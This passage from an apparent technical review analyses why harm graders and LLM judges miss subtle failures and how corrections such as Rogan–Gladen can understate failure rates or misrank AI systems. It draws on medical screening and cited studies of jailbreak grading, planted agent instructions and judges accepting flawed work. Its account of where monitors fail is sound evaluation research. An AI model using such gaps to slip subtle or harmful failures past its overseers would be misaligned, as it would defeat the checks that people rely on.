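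In medicine, severe disease is usually easier to detect, as with advanced colon cancers and COVID-19 infections with a high viral load. If harm graders followed the same pattern, they would mostly miss mild harms. The claim that graders miss the worst failures most often therefore needs separate evidence.

Sensitivity counts every failure equally, so it can be high even when a grader misses a few severe failures that do much of the damage. Suppose a grader catches 950 of 1,000 mild failures and 5 of 10 severe ones. Its sensitivity is about 95%. But if each severe failure does as much damage as 100 mild ones, the failures it missed account for more than a quarter of the total damage.

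### Sensitivity at each level of severity

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, tested graders on 988 harmful answers that people had sorted into four levels of severity. To get answers at every level, they had language models rewrite harmful answers four ways, and annotators discarded the rewrites that did not fit their level. The table lists five of the graders and the share of answers each one flagged. BingoGuard is the researchers' own grader.

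| Grader | Level 1 (mildest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (most severe) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10.2% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 58.6% |
| WildGuard | 6.5% | 50.0% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 65.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 14.7% | 69.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% | 68.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 76.5% |
| BingoGuard | 19.3% | 75.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 79.4% |

Every grader caught far more answers at levels 3 and 4 than at level 1. Sensitivity levelled off between levels 3 and 4, and fell by 2 to 3 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard.

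However, the severity scale partly measures how obvious the harm is. Yin and colleagues based it on seven criteria, including whether an answer is graphic, whether it endorses the harm and whether it is harmful regardless of context. In their example of a request for bomb-making instructions, a mild answer discusses the subject critically, while the most severe one gives usable instructions and encourages the user. The severe answers may have been easier to catch because they were more explicit, and the results don't show whether a severe answer in neutral language would be caught as often.

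The low figures for level 1 may also reflect different definitions of harm. Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of the data they used to train BingoGuard to tell safe answers from unsafe ones, because including them hurt its results on other benchmarks. They suggest that other safety policies may treat such answers as safe. Different definitions are less likely to explain the rise from level 2 to level 3, which is still 31 points for Llama Guard 3.

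A grader's scores don't always match the severity of the answers, even on this set. The set contained several answers of different severity for 279 requests. Llama Guard 3's scores put the answers in the wrong order for 56 of these requests, and BingoGuard's did so for 80.

*FigSIM* (2026), which covers literal and figurative memes about suicide, comes closer to holding severity constant while conspicuousness varies. At the same level of suicide severity, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety tended to give figurative memes a lower self-harm score than literal ones. The dataset has no labels for harmfulness, so it can't show how many of the low-scoring memes the classifier should have flagged.

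### When severe harm looks ordinary

Severe harms are most likely to be hard to notice when the damage depends on something the wording does not reveal. Errors in specialist subjects are one example, since a fatal drug dose can read just like a safe one. A harmful omission may be even harder to spot. If someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack and an AI system recommends rest without mentioning an ambulance, no single sentence in the answer is harmful. An AI agent can also do competent work with a hidden flaw, such as a program that does everything the user asked but sends customer records to the wrong address.

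Some research on judges is relevant to these cases, though it measures the quality or success of the work rather than harm. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025), four language-model judges and three people with psychiatric training rated replies to 1,000 conversations about mental health. The judges gave systematically higher ratings than the experts, and their safety ratings were partly unreliable. But Badawi and colleagues measured agreement using each AI system's average rating across all the conversations. A handful of dangerous replies would barely change that average, so the study can't show how many such replies the judges missed.

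*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long tasks that AI agents carried out on a computer. It warns that a judge may decide that the requested output exists but overlook one action that makes the whole attempt unacceptable. When the judge Qwen 3.6 27B did not receive the user's instruction, it rated 98.9% of the attempts as successful, whether or not they matched that instruction. Completed work therefore looked successful on its own, and the judge had to have the instruction and apply it correctly to recognise that the agent had done the wrong thing.

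Judges can also mistake the appearance of care for actual care. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that judges tended to reward agents for retrying after an error, even when an agent repeated exactly the call that had failed.

### Cancers found between screenings

In medicine, breast cancer screening seems to miss the worst disease most often. An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* (Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues, 2020) compared 206 interval cancers with 705 screen-detected cancers in Manitoba, Canada, where women aged 50 to 64 had a mammogram about every two years.

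| | Interval cancers | Screen-detected cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest grade (most abnormal cells) | 49% | 25% |
| Earliest stage at diagnosis | 25% | 63% |
| Deaths from breast cancer | 29 of 206 (14%) | 20 of 705 (3%) |

The risk of death from breast cancer was 3.55 times as high for interval cancers as for cancers found by screening (95% confidence interval 2.01 to 6.28), after adjustment for the earlier diagnosis that screening brings.

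This pattern can arise even if mammograms detect aggressive and slow-growing tumours equally well. Suppose that women have a mammogram every two years and that it never misses a visible tumour. A slow tumour is visible for four years before it causes symptoms, so a mammogram always finds it first. A fast tumour is visible for only six months, so a mammogram has a one in four chance of falling within that time. Out of 100 tumours of each kind, screening finds all 100 slow ones and 25 fast ones. The 75 tumours that cause symptoms between screenings are all fast-growing.

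Epidemiologists call this length bias, and Niraula and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for it. Measurements of tumour growth fit the explanation. In *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)*, 50% of interval cancers had a high level of Ki67, a marker of dividing cells, compared with 18.9% of screen-detected cancers.

*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviews studies in which radiologists went back to the mammograms taken before interval cancers were found. It reports that the original readers had missed about 20% to 25% of these cancers, and that most of the rest had not been visible at the time.

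Interval cancers also resemble cancers in women who were never screened, according to Houssami and Hunter. This suggests that screen-detected cancers are unusually mild, not that interval cancers are unusually aggressive. *Severity and risk factors of interval breast cancer in Queensland, Australia* partly supports this. The odds of a high-grade tumour were 2.36 times as high for interval cancers as for screen-detected ones, but about the same as for other cancers found through symptoms (odds ratio 0.99). However, interval cancers were more often triple-negative, an aggressive type, than those other symptomatic cancers, so selection by screening may not fully explain why interval cancers are more severe than screen-detected ones.

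*Comparison of Mortality Among Participants of Women's Health Initiative Trials* found higher breast cancer mortality in women whose interval cancers appeared within a year of a normal mammogram than in women with screen-detected cancers. It found no difference when the interval cancers appeared between one and two and a half years after the mammogram.

Lower survival among women whose cancers readers missed doesn't establish that severe cancers are harder to see, because missed cancers are also treated later and may become more dangerous in the meantime. In a Welsh study that Houssami and Hunter summarise, 55% of women with missed cancers were alive after ten years, compared with 82% of women with screen-detected cancers. Survival was also low, at 54%, for interval cancers that did not show on a mammogram even at diagnosis, but it was 78% for those that had become visible by then.

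Length bias doesn't directly apply to a harm grader that reads every output, because there is no gap between screenings. It could apply to a team that audits an AI system only every few months, if some kinds of failure appear and disappear between audits.

A second kind of selection is more relevant to graders. Interval cancers are found because they cause symptoms. A slow-growing tumour that a reader misses often causes no symptoms before the next mammogram detects it, so it is counted as screen-detected. Similarly, developers may learn about a grader's misses from complaints and incidents, which mostly reveal failures that did obvious damage.

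Suppose a grader misses 500 of 1,000 mild failures and 20 of 100 severe ones. If complaints reveal 1% of the missed mild failures and 80% of the missed severe ones, the developer will learn of 5 mild misses and 16 severe ones. The grader would appear to miss mainly severe failures, even though it misses 50% of mild failures and only 20% of severe ones.

### Failures unlike the validation cases

A validation set can't show how well a grader catches a novel kind of failure, because the set contains no examples of it. Ray (2026) found in *What Can Be Enforced?* that Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations in a small curated set of agent actions, with a 9% false alarm rate, but 54% of the malicious instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, with a 10% false alarm rate.

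The false alarm rates are so close that a stricter threshold can't explain the gap. But the second figure covers only 35 texts, and these were instructions that an attacker might plant in an email or web page for an agent to read, not violations that agents had committed. An instruction to send a payment, for example, may look harmless unless the grader knows who wrote it. The planted instructions may therefore have been both subtler than the curated violations and less familiar to a classifier built to recognise harmful content.

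Cases can also differ from the validation set in length. In the AgentRewardBench figures that Ameur and colleagues cite, sensitivity to success fell from the shortest third of attempts to the longest, from 84% to 18% for a judge called AER, from 88% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 88% to 48% for GPT-4o-mini. The judges may even have caught more of the failures among long attempts, if they became more likely to reject any long attempt. The longest group also includes attempts that reached a length limit, which may have made success harder to recognise.

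*Aligning Agents via Planning* provides some evidence that judges also become less accurate overall as the records of agents' work get longer. Their accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. A developer who validates a judge on short tasks and then uses it on long ones could badly overestimate its accuracy. Neither set of figures concerns harm, however.

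### Failures by more capable agents

An AI system more capable than those in the validation set may also fail in ways that are harder to recognise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether fixed judges accept more failed work as the agents producing it improve.

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real problems in open-source software. An agent submits a patch, a set of code changes, and the software's own tests determine whether it works. Li took patches for 250 problems from 35 public versions of one agent program, mini-SWE-agent, running different language models and settings. The versions solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the problems. Each judge received the problem description and the patch, but not the test results, and decided whether the patch solved the problem.

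Li planned to use four judges, but a service outage left one, Claude Opus 5.5, with incomplete results, so the main analysis uses the other three. Li treats a working patch as the positive. The study's false positives are therefore missed failures, meaning failed patches that a judge accepted.

More capable agents tend to fail on different problems from weaker ones, which alone could change how often judges accept their failures. Li therefore compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same problem. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily the judge accepted its failures in this comparison. A correlation of 1 would mean that the agents ranked in the same order on both measures.

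| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range across the 35 agents | Correlation, 35 mini-SWE-agent versions | Correlation, 8 OpenHands versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 0.827 | 0.905 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 0.764 | 0.976 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 0.865 | 0.952 |
| Average | | | 0.819 | 0.944 |

On the same problems, the judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. They also accepted the more capable agents' working patches more often, but by a smaller margin, so they were worse at telling those agents' working patches from their failed ones.

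The last column comes from a follow-up with OpenHands, a different agent program. Li fixed the follow-up's design after seeing the original results but before seeing the new verdicts. The average correlation was 0.944, and it stayed above 0.91 whichever of the eight versions Li left out. This shows that the pattern is not peculiar to mini-SWE-agent, but because the follow-up used the same 250 problems and the same judges, it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

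The tests may have wrongly rejected some correct patches, which could produce the same pattern if it happened more often with capable agents. Li had another language model, GPT-5.5, review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, with access to the maintainers' own solution. It disputed the test result for 41 of them (23%), but no more often for capable agents than for weak ones. But GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the judges, and no human had checked the patches.

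It is unclear why the judges accepted more failures from capable agents. The agents' own accounts of their work could not have misled the judges in the main experiment, because the judges never received them. When Li added these accounts to a random selection of the judging requests, the share of failed patches that each judge accepted changed by less than 2 percentage points.

Another possibility is that capable agents produce near misses. If so, judges might accept more failures on problems that other agents had solved. They did on AgentRewardBench's web tasks, but they accepted fewer on SWE-bench. This is only an indirect test, because the number of other agents that solve a problem doesn't show how close a particular patch came to solving it.

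The pattern also doesn't hold for every judge. Li had four judges grade customer-service conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a weaker agent, GPT-4o. Three judges accepted Claude's failures 17 to 23 points more often than GPT-4o's. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, accepted GPT-4o's failures slightly more often. It also rejected many of Claude's successes, often because Claude had broken a rule against using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The benchmark's scoring ignored that rule. On the retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude, although GPT-4o's actual success rate was 9.0 points lower.

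All of this evidence on capability is observational. The agents differ in their language models, settings and release dates, so Li can't isolate the effect of capability. A patch that fails its tests also isn't necessarily harmful. The results give developers a reason to check whether a harm grader that caught an older system's failures also catches a newer system's, but they don't show how much the grader's sensitivity would fall.

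Li also examined how these errors affect comparisons between an agent and its successor. Across three judges and 20 pairs of versions chosen in advance, the judged improvement differed from the tested improvement by 3.8 percentage points on average. One update to an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its tested success rate by 0.4 points, but the judged improvement was 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

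When Li corrected each new version's score using the judge's error rates on the old version, the average error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and 59 of the 60 comparisons got worse. Some of this increase would occur even if a judge's error rates were the same on both versions, because the correction magnifies random error when a judge is only slightly better than chance. But in simulations of such judges, the correction multiplied the average error by only about 1.5 to 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The increase was much smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it graded before the outage, so the error added by reusing old error rates can vary widely between judges.

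## What does uneven sensitivity do to a corrected failure rate?

A corrected failure rate is still too low if the grader misses subtle failures more often than blatant ones and blatant ones make up a larger share of the failures in the validation set than in the target set. With no false alarms, the corrected count equals the true count times the grader's sensitivity on the target set, divided by its sensitivity on the validation set. The correction can also leave two AI systems ranked in the wrong order. A larger validation set with the same mix narrows the error bars without removing the bias.

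### Deriving the correction

Rogan and Gladen published their correction for medical screening in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive it in a few steps in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Let R be the true failure rate, F the flagged rate, S the grader's sensitivity and C its specificity.

Every flagged output is either a failure that the grader caught or a harmless output that it flagged by mistake. Failures make up a share R of the outputs, and the grader flags a share S of them. Harmless outputs make up the other 1 − R, and the grader flags a share 1 − C of those. So

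F = R × S + (1 − R) × (1 − C).

Gathering the terms that contain R gives

F = R × (S + C − 1) + (1 − C),

and solving for R gives the correction:

R = (F + C − 1) ÷ (S + C − 1).

The first bracket is the flagged rate minus the false alarm rate, and the second is the Youden index. If the index is zero, the flagged rate is the same whatever the true rate is, and the formula has no answer.

Now suppose that the developer has the right specificity but uses the validation set's sensitivity, Sᵥ, when the sensitivity on the target set is S. According to the second equation, F + C − 1 equals R × (S + C − 1), so the correction gives

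estimated rate = R × (S + C − 1) ÷ (Sᵥ + C − 1).

With no false alarms, C is 1 and the estimate is R × S ÷ Sᵥ, so it is wrong by the same proportion whether failures are common or rare.

### An example with 200 failures

Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 outputs, of which 200 are failures. The grader raises no false alarms.

| Kind of failure | Failures | Sensitivity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
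| Blatant | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Subtle | 160 | 40% | 64 |
| Total | 200 | 51% | 102 |

The developer measured the grader's sensitivity on a validation set in which 90% of the failures were blatant, and got 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895. Dividing the 102 flagged failures by 0.895 gives a corrected count of 114. The correction adds only 12 failures, although the grader missed 98.

A developer might put a confidence interval around the figure of 114. The next table shows the 95% interval for validation sets of three sizes with the same mix, counting only chance error in the measured sensitivity.

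| Failures in the validation set | Corrected count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 114 | 107 to 122 |
| 1,000 | 114 | 112 to 116 |
| 10,000 | 114 | 113 to 115 |

None of the intervals comes near 200, and each tenfold increase in labelling makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Lee and colleagues base their confidence intervals on a fuller formula, which also allows for chance in the target set and in the measured specificity. If n is the number of target outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless validation cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

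[F(1 − F)/n + R²S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − R)²C(1 − C)/m₀] ÷ (S + C − 1)².

In the example, with 1,000 harmful validation cases, this widens the interval to about 92 to 136, mostly because 102 flags is a small number. The interval still excludes 200. Each term in the first bracket shrinks as a sample grows, and no term measures how far the validation failures differ from the target failures. Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed labelling budget between the two classes to make the interval as short as possible. This is useful when the case mixes match, but it can't detect a mismatch.

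### Two systems in the wrong order

Suppose the developer uses the same grader and the same 0.895 to compare two systems that each produced 100,000 outputs. All of system A's failures are blatant, and all of system B's are subtle.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 100 | 150 |
| Flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Corrected count | 106 | 67 |

System B fails 50% more often than system A, but after correction it appears to fail about a third less often. The flagged counts were already in the wrong order, and a shared correction can't change that order because it subtracts the same false alarm rate from both systems and divides both results by the same Youden index. The correction widens the false gap from 35 failures to 39.

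This is differential misclassification, with the two systems as the groups. Edwards and colleagues advise correcting each group with its own sensitivity and specificity, and using one overall pair only if the error rates don't differ between groups.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different failure rates when the true rates are the same. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which jailbreaks succeed half the time against each of two systems and a judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second. The Youden index is 0.60 on both, so neither accuracy nor the Youden index alone would reveal that the judge's errors differ between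 the systems.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, provide a real example. They tested Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B models with a jailbreak called GCG, which adds an automatically chosen string of characters to a request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers, and eight automated graders judged them too. The table shows the results for one grader, the HarmBench classifier. The counts in the second and third rows are inferred from the paper's totals. The last row applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the classifier's sensitivity (56%) and specificity (99.4%) measured on both models' answers combined.

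| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the human label, of 520 answers | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 17 (77%) | 10 (38%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Failure rate from the classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| Failure rate after a shared correction | 6.9% | 2.4% |

The shared correction gives the correct combined total of 48 failures because its error rates come from these same answers. But it assigns about 36 of them to Llama 2 and 12 to Llama 3, which widens the gap between the models from 2.5 percentage points to 4.5. The human labels show almost no gap, with Llama 3 failing slightly more often.

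Of the 16 Llama 3 failures that the classifier missed, 14 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. A believable fake review has little visible harm, which fits the idea of a subtle failure. But the classifier and the annotator may also have defined harm differently, since the annotator counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm. The numbers are small, and the gap the classifier found between the models was not statistically significant once Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Six of the eight graders put the two models within one point of each other, so this distortion does not affect every grader.

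### What the correction can and can't absorb

Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when failures are more common in the validation set than in the target set. Some methods don't, such as prediction-powered inference, which measures the average gap between a judge's verdicts and the human labels on the validation set, then removes that gap from the judged rate on the target set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if the labelled cases are a random sample of the outputs under study, prediction-powered inference is unbiased and, in large samples, more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

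If they are not, the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the validation set in the example contains 1,000 failures, of which the grader flags 895, and 1,000 harmless outputs, of which it flags none. The grader flags 44.75% of this set, which is 5.25 percentage points below the true failure rate of 50%. Adding 5.25 points to the target set's flagged rate of 0.10% gives 5.35%, or about 5,350 failures. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 114, which is much closer to the true count of 200.

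The Rogan–Gladen correction does better because it allows the failure rate to differ between the two sets and assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. But spectrum bias changes the sensitivity, so allowing for different failure rates does not correct for it.

Lee and colleagues' test on real data could not have detected this problem. They used Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better response, and had GPT-4.1-mini estimate how often each of six models won. For each model, they repeatedly drew a random 10% of the comparisons as the validation set and used the rest as the target set. The correction brought the average error close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. Random splitting gives both sets the same case mix on average, so these results show that the correction works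 when its assumption holds.

Lee and colleagues suggest that future work could split the outputs into groups, such as short and long responses, measure the judge's error rates in each, use them to correct each group's estimate, and then combine the corrected estimates.

In the example, the developer could do this by reading the 102 flagged outputs and sorting them into 38 blatant failures and 64 subtle ones. Dividing 38 by 0.95 gives 40, and dividing 64 by 0.40 gives 160, which total 200. Only 100 of the 1,000 validation failures were subtle, so the grader's sensitivity on subtle failures could plausibly be from about 30% to 50%, which puts the corrected total between about 169 and 251. This interval is much wider than 112 to 116, but it includes the correct total.

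The groups have to separate the failures that the grader usually catches from those it often misses. If the developer had grouped outputs by length, and short and long failures were equally subtle, each group would have had the same bias as before and the total would still have been 114. Finer groups also require more labels. If the grader catches none of the failures in a group, there are no flags to scale up.

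Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range when the validation set doesn't cover a kind of case. In one of their simulated examples, an AI agent's attempts at tasks fall into four groups, and the group or groups without usable error rates make up 20% of attempts. The covered groups contribute 44.5 percentage points to the agent's overall success rate. The rest could contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short attempts to all attempts gives 43.1%, which is below that range.

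### A formula for the error

Ameur and colleagues prove a general result for the case where both sensitivity and specificity may differ between the two sets. They call it transport bias, because someone has carried the error rates from one set of cases to another. With enough data, the corrected rate differs from the true rate by

[R × (S − Sᵥ) + (1 − R) × (Cᵥ − C)] ÷ (Sᵥ + Cᵥ − 1),

where Sᵥ and Cᵥ come from the validation set, and S and C are the values on the target set. In the 200-failure example, R is 0.002, S − Sᵥ is −0.385, the specificity term is zero and the Youden index is 0.895. The error is −0.00086, or 86 failures too few in 100,000 outputs.

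The theorem applies even if the judge has no information about which system it is grading. It assumes that the judge treats outputs alike if they have the same kind and true label, whichever system produced them.

A comparison therefore reverses exactly when the difference between the two errors is larger than the true difference between the systems. In the two-system example, the corrected count is about 6 too high for system A and 83 too low for system B. These errors differ by 89, which is more than the true difference of 50.

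Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents whose attempts differed in kind. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates for the validation set, so any remaining error came from applying those rates to the agents. The corrected success rate was off by 16.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 24.5 points for one agent. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Using one average for every agent caused this failure. When the researchers instead used the judge's true error rates for each kind of attempt, the average error fell to 1.8 points and the intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time.

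These agents were partly artificial, and Ameur and colleagues say tests with real agents and live judges are still needed. But they cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench that corrected each real agent's success rate using error rates measured on the other agents. The corrected rates ranged from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 points too low.

Taking a majority vote over several runs of the grader is not a reliable remedy, because voting makes the grader's more common verdict on each kind of failure even more common. Suppose the grader in the 200-failure example judges each output three times and its errors are independent. Its sensitivity rises from 95% to 99% on blatant failures but falls from 40% to 35% on subtle ones. Validation sensitivity rises from 0.895 to 0.929, the number of flags falls from 102 to 96, and the corrected count falls from 114 to 103. In practice, repeated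 verdicts on the same text tend to agree, so the effect would be smaller.

### Weak graders magnify the error

The error formula divides by the Youden index, so the same mismatch causes a larger error with a weaker grader. Suppose half of a system's outputs are failures and the validation sensitivity is 10 percentage points too high. The corrected rate is then about 6 points too low with a Youden index of 0.9 and 25 points too low with an index of 0.2. The index ranged from 0.81 to about 0.05 among the four graders Gao compared on HarmBench answers.

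*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and shows how serious this can be in practice. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct choice. The answer key served as the reference standard. A positive here is a correct answer. The judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but 75% of Gemma's.

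The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Both models corrected with the error rates for Qwen | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Each model corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

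Gemma was the more accurate model, but both judges rated it lower. The shared correction divided that false difference by the Youden index measured on Qwen's answers. For Mistral Large, this index was 0.38, so the correction more than doubled the difference. Using each model's own error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden index of only 0.09.

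Fiedler proposes comparing a judge's Youden index on the two models before sharing a correction between them. In biology, this check gave a clear warning. In mathematics, the difference in the index was small enough to be due to chance, yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction gave a difference of −8.9 points, further from the true +0.3 than the uncorrected −4.6. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in the index as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

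### When the correction still helps

If the grader raises no false alarms and the only mistake is a validation sensitivity that is too high, the corrected count always lies between the flagged count and the true count. Dividing the flagged count by a sensitivity below one raises it, but not by enough when that sensitivity is overstated. In the 200-failure example, the corrected count of 114 is slightly closer to the true count than the flagged count of 102.

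False alarms can bring the uncorrected count close to the true number of failures by chance. If the grader in the example also flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs, it would flag about 202 outputs in total, almost exactly the number of failures, although half the flags would be wrong. Correcting with the right specificity would bring the count back down to 114.

Error rates also sometimes carry over well. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used one system's answers to Chatbot Arena prompts to learn how to convert a judge's scores into those of a stronger model, GPT-5. The conversion also worked for a copy of that system, a premium version and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose converted scores were too high by 0.31 on average, a large error compared with the paper's example system score of 0.72. The method differs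 from the Rogan–Gladen correction and measures helpfulness rather than harm, but the result suggests that the danger is greatest when the new system behaves very differently from the one used for validation.

A validation set can also be too hard. Suppose that only 10% of its failures are blatant, so the measured sensitivity is 0.455, and that the target set contains 160 blatant failures and 40 subtle ones. The grader flags 168 of the 200, and the correction raises this to 369, which is much further from the true count than the original 168. Applying the sensitivity from Crayton's deliberately difficult sample to ordinary responses would have a similar effect, making the corrected count almost half as high again as the true one. In Li's comparisons of coding agents, correcting with an older version's error rates usually increased the error, which is further evidence that a correction can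 be worse than none.

### Rare failures and false alarms

When failures are rare, a tiny error in specificity can matter more than a large error in sensitivity. The error formula multiplies the sensitivity error by R and the specificity error by 1 − R. With 200 failures in 100,000 outputs, 1 − R is 499 times R. The next table uses that earlier example, with the validation sensitivity still at 0.895.

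| True specificity | Specificity used in the correction | Outputs flagged | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 102 | 114 |
| 99.9% | 100% | 202 | 225 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 102 | 2 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity changes the estimate by more than 100 failures. In the second row, the two errors partly cancel, and the corrected count is too high even though the grader misses half of the failures. Spectrum bias in sensitivity therefore guarantees that a corrected rate is too low only if the specificity is right, or nearly so.

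Edwards and colleagues give a medical example. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. Almost all of the change comes from the single false positive among the 32. If there had been none, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, and if there had been two, it would have been below zero. The standard error of the corrected estimate, 3.7 percentage points, is larger than the estimate.

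A corrected rate below zero is at least a sign that something is wrong. The HarmBench classifier had a false alarm rate of 16% on Gao's answers. In Wan and colleagues' data, the same classifier flagged only 4.4% and 1.9% of the answers, so a correction with Gao's error rates would give failure rates of −14% and −17%. When failures are rare, an overestimate of sensitivity produces no such sign, and the corrected count of 114 in the example looks plausible.

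False alarms can also differ between systems. Wan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which gave failure rates of 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, the opposite of the HarmBench classifier's ranking. Of the 40 Llama 3 answers it flagged, 34 were harmless by the human label. Most of those 34 were refusals to help with bombs or other weapons, which the tool apparently flagged because they mentioned weapons.

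False alarms accumulate when an evaluation counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many attempts. With a false alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, a hundred harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* adjusted attack success rates for the chance that a flagged answer is harmful, and the rates for several attacks fell sharply. Such an adjustment corrects for false alarms but can't account for harmful answers the judge missed.

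## How can sensitivity be measured on the failures that matter?

The most dependable method is to have people label a random sample of the target outputs, but this takes many labels when failures are rare. Methods that need fewer labels either reuse a sensitivity measured elsewhere or measure it on cases written to test the grader, so they rely on assumptions about failures that nobody has seen.

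### Reporting each kind of failure separately

A team that already has a validation set can sort its failures by kind and report how many of each kind the grader caught. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives counts that show why this is worth doing. The paper tested a language model judge that looked for harm done by AI agents in three test environments. One version of the judge read the trajectory (the record of what the agent did and said). Another couldn't see the trajectory but could inspect the files and other data the agent left behind. The table adds 95% intervals calculated from the paper's counts.

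| Environment | Failures | Caught from the trajectory | Caught from the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 30 (68%, interval 53% to 80%) | 39 (89%, 76% to 95%) |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 (23%, 10% to 43%) | 21 (95%, 78% to 99%) |
| OS-Harm, a set of computer-use tasks | 61 | 41 (67%, 55% to 78%) | 39 (64%, 51% to 75%) |
| All | 127 | 76 (60%, 51% to 68%) | 99 (78%, 70% to 84%) |

The trajectory judge's sensitivity was 60% overall but less than half that in the browser. Setia and colleagues point out that you can read a typed command's effect from its text, while a click doesn't show its effect, which may be why the browser trajectories revealed so little.

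The intervals matter because subtle failures are often the smallest group. The usual textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, works badly for small groups. If a grader catches 8 of 10 subtle failures, it runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If the grader catches all 10, it runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Elie and Coste used for the smear test, avoids both problems. For a measured sensitivity p on n failures, its limits are

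[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 of 10, the limits are 49% and 94%, so the grader could be missing half of all subtle failures or about one in 17. For 80 of 100, they are 71% and 87%.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the failures resemble one another. Many of the file-system and browser failures were variants of the same tasks, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated failures. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks, 10 from each of 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false finding that one system was better than another in 19% of runs. Allowing for similarity within a repository reduced this to 3.5%.

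### Several features at once

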